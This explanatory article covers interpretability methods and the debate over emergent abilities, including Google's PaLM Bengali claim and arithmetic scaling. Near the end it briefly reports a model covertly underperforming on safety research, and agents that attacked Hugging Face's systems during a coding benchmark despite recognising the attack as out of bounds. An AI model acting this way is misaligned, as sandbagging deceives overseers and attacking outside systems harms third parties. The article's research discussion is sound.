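# Emergent Reasoning in Large Language Models: What Developers Say They Cannot Explain and What Interpretability Can

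## What it means to understand a language model's ability

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model produces whole answers by predicting one small piece of text after another, and these answers include correct sums, conclusions that join several facts, and proofs of theorems. No programmer wrote a procedure for any of these. Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 colleagues write in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability is the field that looks for those mechanisms in a model's weights and internal states.

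When people say that nobody understands how a model does something, "how" can refer to several different questions. Researchers have answered some of them much better than others.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits a prompt, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers set during training. Transformers vary enormously in size. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses one small enough to be a convenient example, with about 100 million adjustable numbers, a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers.

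The 768 numbers at each position are the start of the residual stream, the vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Twelve layers do this in turn, each with 12 attention heads that move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at every position, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each position up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products. The larger the total, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes a weighted average of the values and adds the result to the stream. In the example, a head at "is" might bring in information about "financial records".

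The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer comes after the heads and handles each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers into 3,072, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron, so the whole model has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), makes a rough distinction between attention, which mostly moves information across the text, and MLP layers, which transform that information and often retrieve facts.

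Since every part only adds to the stream, the last vector at any position is a sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

*final vector = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLP layers added*

This makes transformers comparatively easy to analyze in parts, because a researcher can ask how much each component contributed. But what layer 9 adds depends on what layers 1 to 8 have already added.

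At the last position, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each of the 2,200 tokens. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by the total gives probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, perhaps "an", appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, which the model has not yet produced, so the prompt is a good test case.

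### What the engineers chose and what they did not

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. They start out random. During pretraining, the model receives existing text and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. A separate algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, which compares the researchers' role to a gardener's, this process repeats trillions of times. The Chinese company Alibaba first trained its Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It then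 trained them on about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, and finally on long documents.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a grading procedure scores them. A program can check a sum or run code, and a second model trained on human preferences can score prose. The update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. When the grader scores only the final result, the model isn't corrected at every token against an existing text, as it is in pretraining, so it may end up writing intermediate steps that nobody demonstrated.

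The basic code for training and running a language model is short. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a program of about 200 lines that does both for a small model without outside software libraries. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his opening comment, where he describes the file as "the complete algorithm" and everything else as efficiency. An engineer can explain every line, but none of the lines is a rule for adding numbers or choosing English articles. If the model has such rules, they are in the weights, which were found by an automatic search that favoured lower loss, whatever internal procedure achieved it.

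The word "algorithm" can mean either the sequence of matrix multiplications that people wrote or the procedure those multiplications carry out once training has set the weights, which nobody wrote. Studying that procedure is like reading a program in machine code with a full manual for the processor but no source code or comments. Engineers can print every weight and record every intermediate number while the model answers a prompt, which is more than any neuroscientist can get from a brain. As Quanta Magazine points out, that still doesn't let them predict what the model will do with a new prompt.

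### Three questions about one ability

A behavioural description records what a model does on given inputs, including where it fails, but not how it works internally. A training explanation covers why the data, objective and learning process produced the ability when they did. A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal computation that produces the behaviour. The textbook definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be "localized, compositional, predictive on new examples, and testable by interventions". This means it must identify particular parts of the model, show how they combine, and make predictions that can be tested by altering those parts.

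Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models of several sizes prompts like the one about financial records. All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, wrote "a" every time, including before "accountant". Success on "an" rose through the middle sizes and passed 80% at 14 billion. (Whether such a rise counts as an "emergent" ability depends on a definition and on how one measures it.)

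That is a good behavioural description, but it leaves the internal mechanism almost entirely unexplained. The large model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase, or it might represent the coming noun first and fit the article to it, and either mechanism would produce the same scores.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for features, patterns of internal activity that stand for a recognisable concept. In the model with 14 billion weights, they found features for "accountant" that were already active at the word "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse, but only where the right answer was "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Boosting randomly chosen features did not bring this improvement. Part of the noun features' influence ran through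 other features that directly promote "a" or "an". When they froze the rest of the features, boosting the noun features helped about as often as it hurt.

This is decent evidence that the model represents the noun early and that the representation affects the article. The paper's argument against the stored-phrase idea is that a similar arrangement appears in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is less plausible. This is weaker evidence than the interventions. The effect is probably not limited to Qwen3. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined 23 language models. Adding a vector to their internal activity to push the answer towards a particular noun shifted the frequency of "a" and "an" to match.

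None of this explains why training produced the mechanism in the large model and only a weak version in the mid-sized ones. Hanna and Ameisen guess that representing a later word and working back from it is difficult to implement, so a model learns to do this only after it has used up simpler ways of lowering its loss. Pretraining may also reduce the pressure to learn it, because the training text supplies the correct "an" at the next step even when the model has failed to predict it. Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiments were run on finished models, and testing either idea would mean changing the training.

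We can also know part of how training produces an ability without knowing how the trained network carries it out. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, note that a model trained only on text, with no access to sound, can learn which words take "an" from the articles that precede them. This identifies information in the data that could give rise to the ability, but doesn't explain what the trained network does with that information.

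### The tools and their typical errors

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, test those hypotheses, and return to an earlier step if a hypothesis fails. No single tool covers the whole cycle.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property. If it succeeds, the vectors carry information about that property. Kim and Lee trained one to tell from a token's starting vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound. The probe could have picked up spelling instead, so they trained it only on words such as "apple" and "banana", where spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in a model from Meta's Llama family, and missed two of 41 and one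 of 50 in the two other models they examined.

Even a careful probe shows only that a network contains some information, not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, but we shouldn't conclude that the model plans ahead.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component by setting its output to zero or to an average value, then checks what the model can no longer do. Two errors are common. Removal can push the network into internal states that never occur in normal operation, so the damage may come from the unusual state rather than from losing the component's function. The opposite error occurs when other components change their behaviour and take over that function, which researchers call self-repair. The removed component can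 then look unimportant even though it normally performs the function.

Patching is gentler, because it replaces an internal state with another that the model really produced. The researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the state of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Stated as a formula:

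*effect of a component = score in the normal run − score in the run with the replaced state*

where the score might be how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The choice of prompts limits the answer. Both prompts ask for a city, so, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, this experiment cannot reveal which components settle that the answer is a city at all. Nor does finding where a fact sits guarantee a good place to edit it. Researchers have sometimes changed a model's answer by altering a different part from the one where they had strong evidence that the fact was stored.

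All these methods need a unit to test. A single neuron is often a poor choice because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers use a learned dictionary instead. They train a second, smaller network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from the dictionary, which is a very large list. They hope each entry corresponds to one concept.

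The typical error here is that the rebuilt vector differs from the original, which can make the model perform worse. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced internal vectors in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's loss rose to that of a model pretrained with only a tenth of the computing power. The labels given to entries can also be unreliable. People usually name an entry by reading the texts that activate it most. In an experiment on BERT, an older language model, annotators gave the same internal direction quite different meanings depending on which collection the texts came from.

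Attribution graphs combine these ideas for a single prompt. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the method in March 2025, according to its paper index, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, dictionary-like networks that imitate the layers' computations, and then calculates how strongly each active feature influences each later one. The resulting diagram runs from the prompt's words through groups of features to the output. Hanna and Ameisen used graphs of this type to find the "accountant" features.

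A graph like this describes the substitute model, which can reach the right output by a different path from the original model's. Anthropic published a study of such failures in July 2025. The method also holds fixed where each attention head attends, so a graph can show what information a head moved without showing why it attended there. A raw graph may have a great many nodes, so people prune and group them before reading it, which introduces their own judgement.

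### When an explanation is good enough

Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network's decisions. They define it as the ability to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They also complain that researchers in the field have regularly presented hypotheses as conclusions.

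One test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour that nobody used to build it. Kim and Lee invented 500 tokens for each model, none of which had occurred in any training text, and varied them only along the internal direction that their probe had found. As the value moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". Because the tokens were new, memory for particular words cannot explain this shift.

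Another test of an explanation is whether it holds up when researchers intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this test. A set of components, or circuit, is necessary to the extent that performance falls when researchers remove it, and sufficient to the extent that performance remains when they disable everything else. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, but 18% after losing the circuit, the necessity score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. Either score means little without a comparison, so the survey recommends also removing random sets of components of the same size.

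An explanation should also state how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for that range. Sharkey and colleagues describe work in which circuits closely matched a model's average performance on a task but poorly matched its performance on individual prompts. In the accountant example, the noun features carried only a small part of the total influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest comes from features that register the need for an article and make both "a" and "an" more likely. If so, the small share is expected, but the explanation covers only the choice between the articles and not why an article comes next at all.

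A reported share applies only to the behaviour and examples tested. In models with one to three billion weights, Kim and Lee reversed 84–90% of article choices by altering a single direction at the most responsive layer. Qwen3 models of about that size mostly failed on "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The results are compatible because Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages in which the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. When they asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, the same direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. Kim and Lee found a quantity that controls the choice of article, but they say they have not identified the exact computation by which the network uses it.

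Researchers have no agreed way to combine such results into an overall verdict. The usual criteria for a circuit are faithfulness (it behaves like the whole model), minimality (it contains nothing superfluous) and completeness (it leaves out nothing important), but measured faithfulness can depend on how researchers carry out the intervention. Barez and colleagues propose a longer list, which adds stability under changes of random seed or wording and a check on whether the explanation helps people predict the model. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare mechanistic explanations. That seems too strong for the narrower claims, since researchers can test a prediction about what happens when they zero the "accountant" features. The criticism is fairer for claims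 to have explained a whole ability, because two research groups can pass different tests on the same model and have no common scale for deciding who has explained more.

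## Google's claim that a model taught itself Bengali, and later statements by developers

Perhaps the best-known story of a language model gaining an ability that nobody gave it comes from the American television programme *60 Minutes*. On 16 April 2023 it showed interviews with executives of Google, which had just released a chatbot called Bard. In the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley says that some AI systems are teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. His example is a Google program that adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know".

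James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then says that after very little prompting in Bengali the program "can now translate all of Bengali", and that Google is now trying to reach a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, says that people in the field call an aspect of this a "black box" because they don't fully understand it and can't quite tell why a model said something or got it wrong. He adds that they have some ideas and their understanding is improving. When Pelley asks why Google released something it doesn't fully understand, Pichai replies that he doesn't think we fully understand the human mind either.

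Only Pelley said that the program had no training in Bengali. Manyika described a skill that appeared after a few prompts, and Pichai was talking about explaining particular outputs. But the broadcast presented the three remarks together, and written coverage soon combined them into one claim. Quartz reported that Manyika had discussed how a Google system "taught itself Bengali".

BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, which has 540 billion weights. Pichai (2022) had already demonstrated its Bengali in his keynote at Google's developer conference in May 2022. He gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in Bengali and in English, and then asked new ones. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh. Pichai called this "not that surprising", since one would expect such content to exist in Bengali, so he evidently assumed that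 the training data included Bengali text. He was more impressed by PaLM's answer to a question about popular pizza toppings in New York, because Bengali texts are less likely to cover that topic. He also said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations, and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate or to answer questions.

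### How much Bengali PaLM's training data contained

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had earlier co-led Google's AI ethics team, responded to the broadcast on Twitter. She cited Google's paper on PaLM (Chowdhery et al., 2022), which she said lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. She wrote that a model trained on Bengali and prompted in Bengali will easily "slide into what it knows of Bengali", and that no AI can speak a language well if its developers never gave it access to that language.

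A share of 0.026% sounds like almost nothing, about one token in 3,850. But the total was enormous. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024) puts it at 780 billion tokens in 124 languages, with about 22% of the data not in English. The amount of Bengali is therefore:

*0.00026 × 780 billion ≈ 203 million tokens*

Even if PaLM's vocabulary splits a typical Bengali word into three tokens, its roughly 200 million Bengali tokens make nearly 70 million words, or several hundred novels. A separate count supports this figure. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found 826,933 Bengali passages in PaLM's data. Together, the two counts imply about 245 tokens per passage, which is plausible for a dataset that is half social media conversations.

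The statement that Google did not train the program on Bengali was false. Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never said this. He said that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate, to answer questions, or to carry information from one language to another while answering. He said PaLM "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". This claim is more reasonable, and the question becomes how PaLM learned to translate rather than how it learned Bengali.

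Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, objected to Manyika's wording. She asked what "all of Bengali" means and how anyone tested it, and she called the claim unscoped and unsubstantiated. The claim is untestable as worded, because no test covers a whole language. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes her further point that performance will "of course" look surprising to people kept ignorant of the training data.

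In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues published results that bear on a narrower version of Manyika's claim, that PaLM could translate Bengali. They had PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia between English and each of 44 other languages. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. From Bengali into English, PaLM scored 30.8 without examples and 35.4 with five examples in the prompt. French scored 47.2 with five examples. PaLM could translate Bengali, though less well than the big European languages.

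In the other direction, when the researchers labelled the languages "English" and "Bengali" and gave no examples, only two thirds of the outputs were in Bengali. The average score was 27.8 on chrF, a similar measure based on sequences of characters. Giving five examples raised it to 47.2. Writing each language's name in that language, with no examples, raised it to 43.5, and 99.5% of the outputs were then in Bengali. Most of the improvement therefore came from making clear which language to write. This fits Mitchell's account of prompting much better than the idea that PaLM learned Bengali from a handful of prompts.

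These behavioural scores show what PaLM could do with one kind of sentence, but not where the ability came from.

### Translations that nobody put there on purpose

Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, wanted to know whether PaLM's training data contained translations by accident. They called this incidental bilingualism. Web pages, forum threads and books often contain text in two languages, and training data that includes enough of them will have many sentences next to their translations.

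To find these, the researchers split the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and ran a program that tags each token with its language. They counted a passage as bilingual if it contained at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row in another language. About 1.4% of passages qualified. Then they read 100 of the English–French passages. More than half contained no translation. Some of these were conversations that switched between languages, some cited foreign titles, and others had unrelated texts on the same page.

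The researchers then picked out the real translations. They split each bilingual passage into sentences and used another neural network to turn every sentence into a vector, with sentences that have the same meaning getting similar vectors whatever their language. They matched each sentence in the less frequent language with the closest sentence in the other, and kept the pair if their vectors were close enough. Further filters removed pairs in which, for example, one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

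The researchers report more than 30 million translation pairs, although their counts for individual languages add up to about 28 million. French has 6.6 million pairs, and Bengali has 43,046, spread over 16,138 passages. The Bengali count contradicts what Pichai told the conference in 2022. Some of the Bengali pairs are surely mistakes, since the tools are automatic and the researchers expect them to be less accurate for languages with little data. They checked quality only for French, where a translation system trained on the mined pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. Still, nearly all of the Bengali pairs would have to be wrong for Pichai's "never" to be roughly true. The method also misses translations of single words and phrases, so the real amount of bilingual material is probably larger.

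To test whether PaLM needed the translations in its training data, the researchers trained smaller models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, on samples that kept PaLM's proportions of four kinds of text: English, non-English, bilingual without translations, and text with translations. They first removed the passages with translations, then all other bilingual passages, and finally all remaining non-English text. Each time, they added other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives the average BLEU scores for translation into English without examples.

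| Training text | 1 billion weights: French, German, Spanish, Italian | 8 billion weights: the same four languages | 8 billion weights: 29 languages with little data, including Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 | 2.6 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 2.0 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

Translations in the training data clearly helped, but less as the model grew. Removing them cut the small model's score for the four European languages by more than half, although passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training text. The larger model lost under two points, or three points (from 30.4 to 27.4) with five examples in the prompt.

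The last row supports Mitchell's claim that a model can't learn a language from nothing. With English-only training, the larger model could still translate from French or German to some extent. According to Briakou and colleagues, this worked only for languages in the Latin alphabet, where shared letters and similar words help. The language tagger had also missed some foreign text. For the group of languages that includes Bengali, almost no translation ability remained.

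This training explanation is a decent one because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect, but it is incomplete for the case that started the argument. Nobody retrained the full PaLM without translations, and the effect shrank as models got larger, so the experiments don't show how much a model with 540 billion weights depended on them. The evidence for Bengali is also thin. Given five examples, the model with 8 billion weights scored 5.8 on translation from Bengali into English, and 2.8 when trained without translations. The score fell as expected, but both scores are too low to be a good guide to a model that scored 35.4.

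Post's statement also needs a correction. Google did not set out to teach PaLM translation, but the training objective rewards predicting the next token, and when a Bengali sentence follows its English original, the model predicts it better by translating. Training on such passages therefore gives the model practice in translation. The same data also contained translations introduced by the name of the language and a colon, a format that researchers later used as a prompt. The search found hundreds of these for French and two for Bengali.

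### Features shared between languages

If large models depend less on translated sentences, something else must connect their languages. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the connection inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs. (The same paper also covers addition and recall in two steps.)

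The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs showed roughly the same route in all three cases. Features for smallness and for "opposite" led to features for largeness, while a separate group of features tracked the language of the prompt and steered the output to "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in the simplified graphs for all three, so the routes overlapped but were far from identical.

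Because a graph describes a substitute model, the researchers then tested the idea on Claude itself, replacing one set of features at a time. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and switched on "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from English, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features worked only at about four times their natural strength or higher, which is a reason for some caution, but the threshold was similar in all three languages.

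A few prompts about "small" could be a special case. The researchers therefore took paragraphs on many topics, with translations, and measured how many active features each pair of texts had in common:

*overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in at least one*

They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while many more were shared in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic concludes in its summary that shared circuitry increases with model size.

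This suggests part of the mechanism by which a model could get by with little Bengali. If a Bengali sentence activates much the same middle-layer features as its English equivalent, the model can use what it learned from English text. It then needs Bengali data only to learn how to map Bengali to those features and back. That would make PaLM's answer about pizza toppings much easier to explain, and it would fit Briakou and colleagues' finding that translated sentences matter less in larger models. But this is an inference from one model to another, since Lindsey and colleagues studied neither PaLM nor Bengali.

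Even for Claude, the explanation is incomplete. One important link, from "opposite" to "large", seems to depend on changes in where the attention heads attend, which the method can't show. The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. They also call English the default output, because the features for largeness push more directly towards English words, while answers in other languages rely more on additional language-specific features.

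In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages, examined them with the same kind of graph, and also found highly similar features across languages. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Claude. Neither the feature swaps in Claude nor the measurements of overlap can explain why training favours a shared representation.

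### What developers say they do not understand

Pichai's "black box" remark was an early example of what heads of AI companies now often say. They differ a good deal in what they say is unknown, though people tend to quote their statements as if they all meant the same thing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the broadest statement in April 2025, when he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He is referring to mechanisms, and explains that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words or sometimes makes a mistake. He also cites his co-founder Chris Olah, who says that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

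The rest of the essay is less bleak than the sentence that everyone quotes. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and had traced circuits, including the sharing of concepts between languages. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and that there are probably millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a few by hand. In a footnote he compares language models to economies and snowflakes, which we understand in principle but not in detail. A fair summary of his position is that researchers understand the general principles and a small sample of the details. (Some researchers went further in 2026 and claimed that the individual neurons of a whole model are readable after all.)

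Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. This is a milder version of Amodei's point. In September 2026, just before the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." This second statement is about AI's effects on the world, and it would be just as true if researchers could explain every weight in a model. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote it in a *Behind the Curtain* column about companies that don't understand how their models think, where readers could easily mistake it for an admission that no one understands how the models work.

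OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is narrower still, because it concerns a single behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and the company did not find the exact cause. A specific admission like this is more informative than a general one because other researchers can look for the cause and know when they have found it.

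### Admission or mystification

Such statements may simply be honest. The Axios column reports that none of the AI companies disputes the basic point, and independent researchers such as Sharkey and colleagues say much the same about the mechanisms that training produces. A company interested only in selling its product would also be unlikely to advertise that it cannot explain how the product works. Amodei himself writes that opacity keeps models out of some financial and safety-critical uses, and that it is a legal obstacle where the law requires an explanation, as with mortgage decisions.

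Bender and Mitchell criticised Pichai's remarks. Mitchell wrote that maintaining a belief in "magic" properties serves Google's public relations. She also suspects that the company does not understand its system and has an incentive not to, according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*. Bender called Pichai's comparison with the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because companies don't release human minds as products. She argued that it invites viewers to think of Bard as a person whose behaviour we have to put up with. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation and lets companies shift accountability onto the systems.

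Amodei also has interests at stake, though they don't make his claims false. He writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and he uses the lack of understanding to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which he already supported.

It seems more useful to ask whether Google could have looked up the answer, and in the Bengali case it could. A published paper listed Bengali, and Google's own researchers were able to search the data for translations. Calling the ability mysterious on television was therefore misleading, as critics said. But nobody can look up in the same way which computation inside PaLM turned a Bengali question into an English answer. Mitchell's figure of 0.026% shows that PaLM had material to learn from, but not how that computation works. Pichai's remark about a black box was therefore defensible, but the programme put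 a bad example just before it.

In an interview with VentureBeat, Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that we can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless we fully understand its internals. He argues that we judge most technologies by whether they work reliably under real conditions. Many effective safety measures, such as filtering a model's answers before they reach the user, don't require looking inside the model. Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capabilities from its power, which depends on the systems that people connect it to. He regards interpretability as valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

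This is convincing for a translation tool. A hospital that wants to use one for Bengali-speaking patients needs error rates on medical conversations much more than a map of shared features. Kapoor's view also removes the excuse that Bender feared, because a regulator can demand tests and disclosure of training data before anyone can explain how the model works internally.

Amodei would reply that tests fail in the cases he worries about most. If a model has learned to deceive, its behaviour under examination is poor evidence, and he compares relying on it to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. The disagreement is therefore about how often serious faults stay hidden from people who can only observe a model's behaviour. An incident in July 2026 gives some support to each side. VandeHei and Allen describe how OpenAI's agents, assigned to solve a coding benchmark, instead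 attacked Hugging Face's systems. One agent's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the attack as out of bounds and had gone ahead because other agents were doing the same. Investigators learned this without interpretability tools, but only after the attack.

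## Sudden jumps on arithmetic tests, and whether the measure creates them

When Google's spokesperson called PaLM's translation an "emergent" capability, he meant that nobody had trained the model to translate. Researchers usually use the word more narrowly, for an ability that small models lack but larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted from the small ones. Arithmetic is their standard example.

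OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. The prompt contained a few solved examples, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The two largest versions scored as follows:

| Test | 13 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
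|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

Memorisation can't explain much of this. The researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model also sometimes failed to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall. How a model adds is a separate question from why its scores jumped. Scores depended on the prompt as well as the model's size. On four-digit addition, the largest model got 4% right with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with several.

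### The definition, and what researchers counted as a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They write that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near random guessing until some size, then climbs well above it.

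"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appeared only once models reached a certain size. That size ranged from 40 million weights, for eight-digit addition by a model that had learned to write out its working, to 540 billion, for a test of word meanings called Word in Context. Many examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests assembled by a large group of volunteers. Two of the researchers sorted 210 of these tasks by hand. They judged that scores had jumped on 25 tasks with GPT-3 or LaMDA, a Google model that preceded PaLM, and on another 42 only with PaLM, for a total of 67, or about a third.

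No type of task stood out as especially prone to jumps, and the arithmetic tasks did not all fall into the same category. The task called "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly with model size. "Modified arithmetic" jumped, and on "multistep arithmetic" no model did better than chance. A task called just "arithmetic" jumped at one billion weights, a pattern that fitted none of the categories.

The authors admit that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. They also set quite a low bar for having an ability. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as appearing in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights, where the model got fewer than one in ten problems right. Random guessing almost never produces the exact answer, so even a few per cent correct counts as well above chance. Someone who wanted a usable calculator would say that the ability appeared at 175 billion weights.

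The Word in Context test better illustrates how hard these jumps are to predict. When the prompt held one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM without those changes, and the version with 540 billion weights scored above chance, so OpenAI's researchers had been wrong about what it would take to improve on GPT-3's flat scores.

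The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed with more than twice as many, and Wei and colleagues think that better training data may be a reason. Addition also now takes far fewer weights than GPT-3 needed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three models with seven to nine billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain why GPT-3 struggled with addition at 13 billion.

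These jumps worried people concerned with safety. If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones presumably can too, and we would learn little about the next model by testing today's.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that researchers had created many of these jumps by their choice of metric, meaning the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Suppose that the right answer has *L* tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If mistakes at different tokens are independent, then:

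*chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L*

*expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)*

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The steps from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8 each remove one wrong token, but the first adds 7 percentage points to the score for whole answers and the second adds 25. Someone who looks only at whole answers will think that the model improved little at first and a great deal later.

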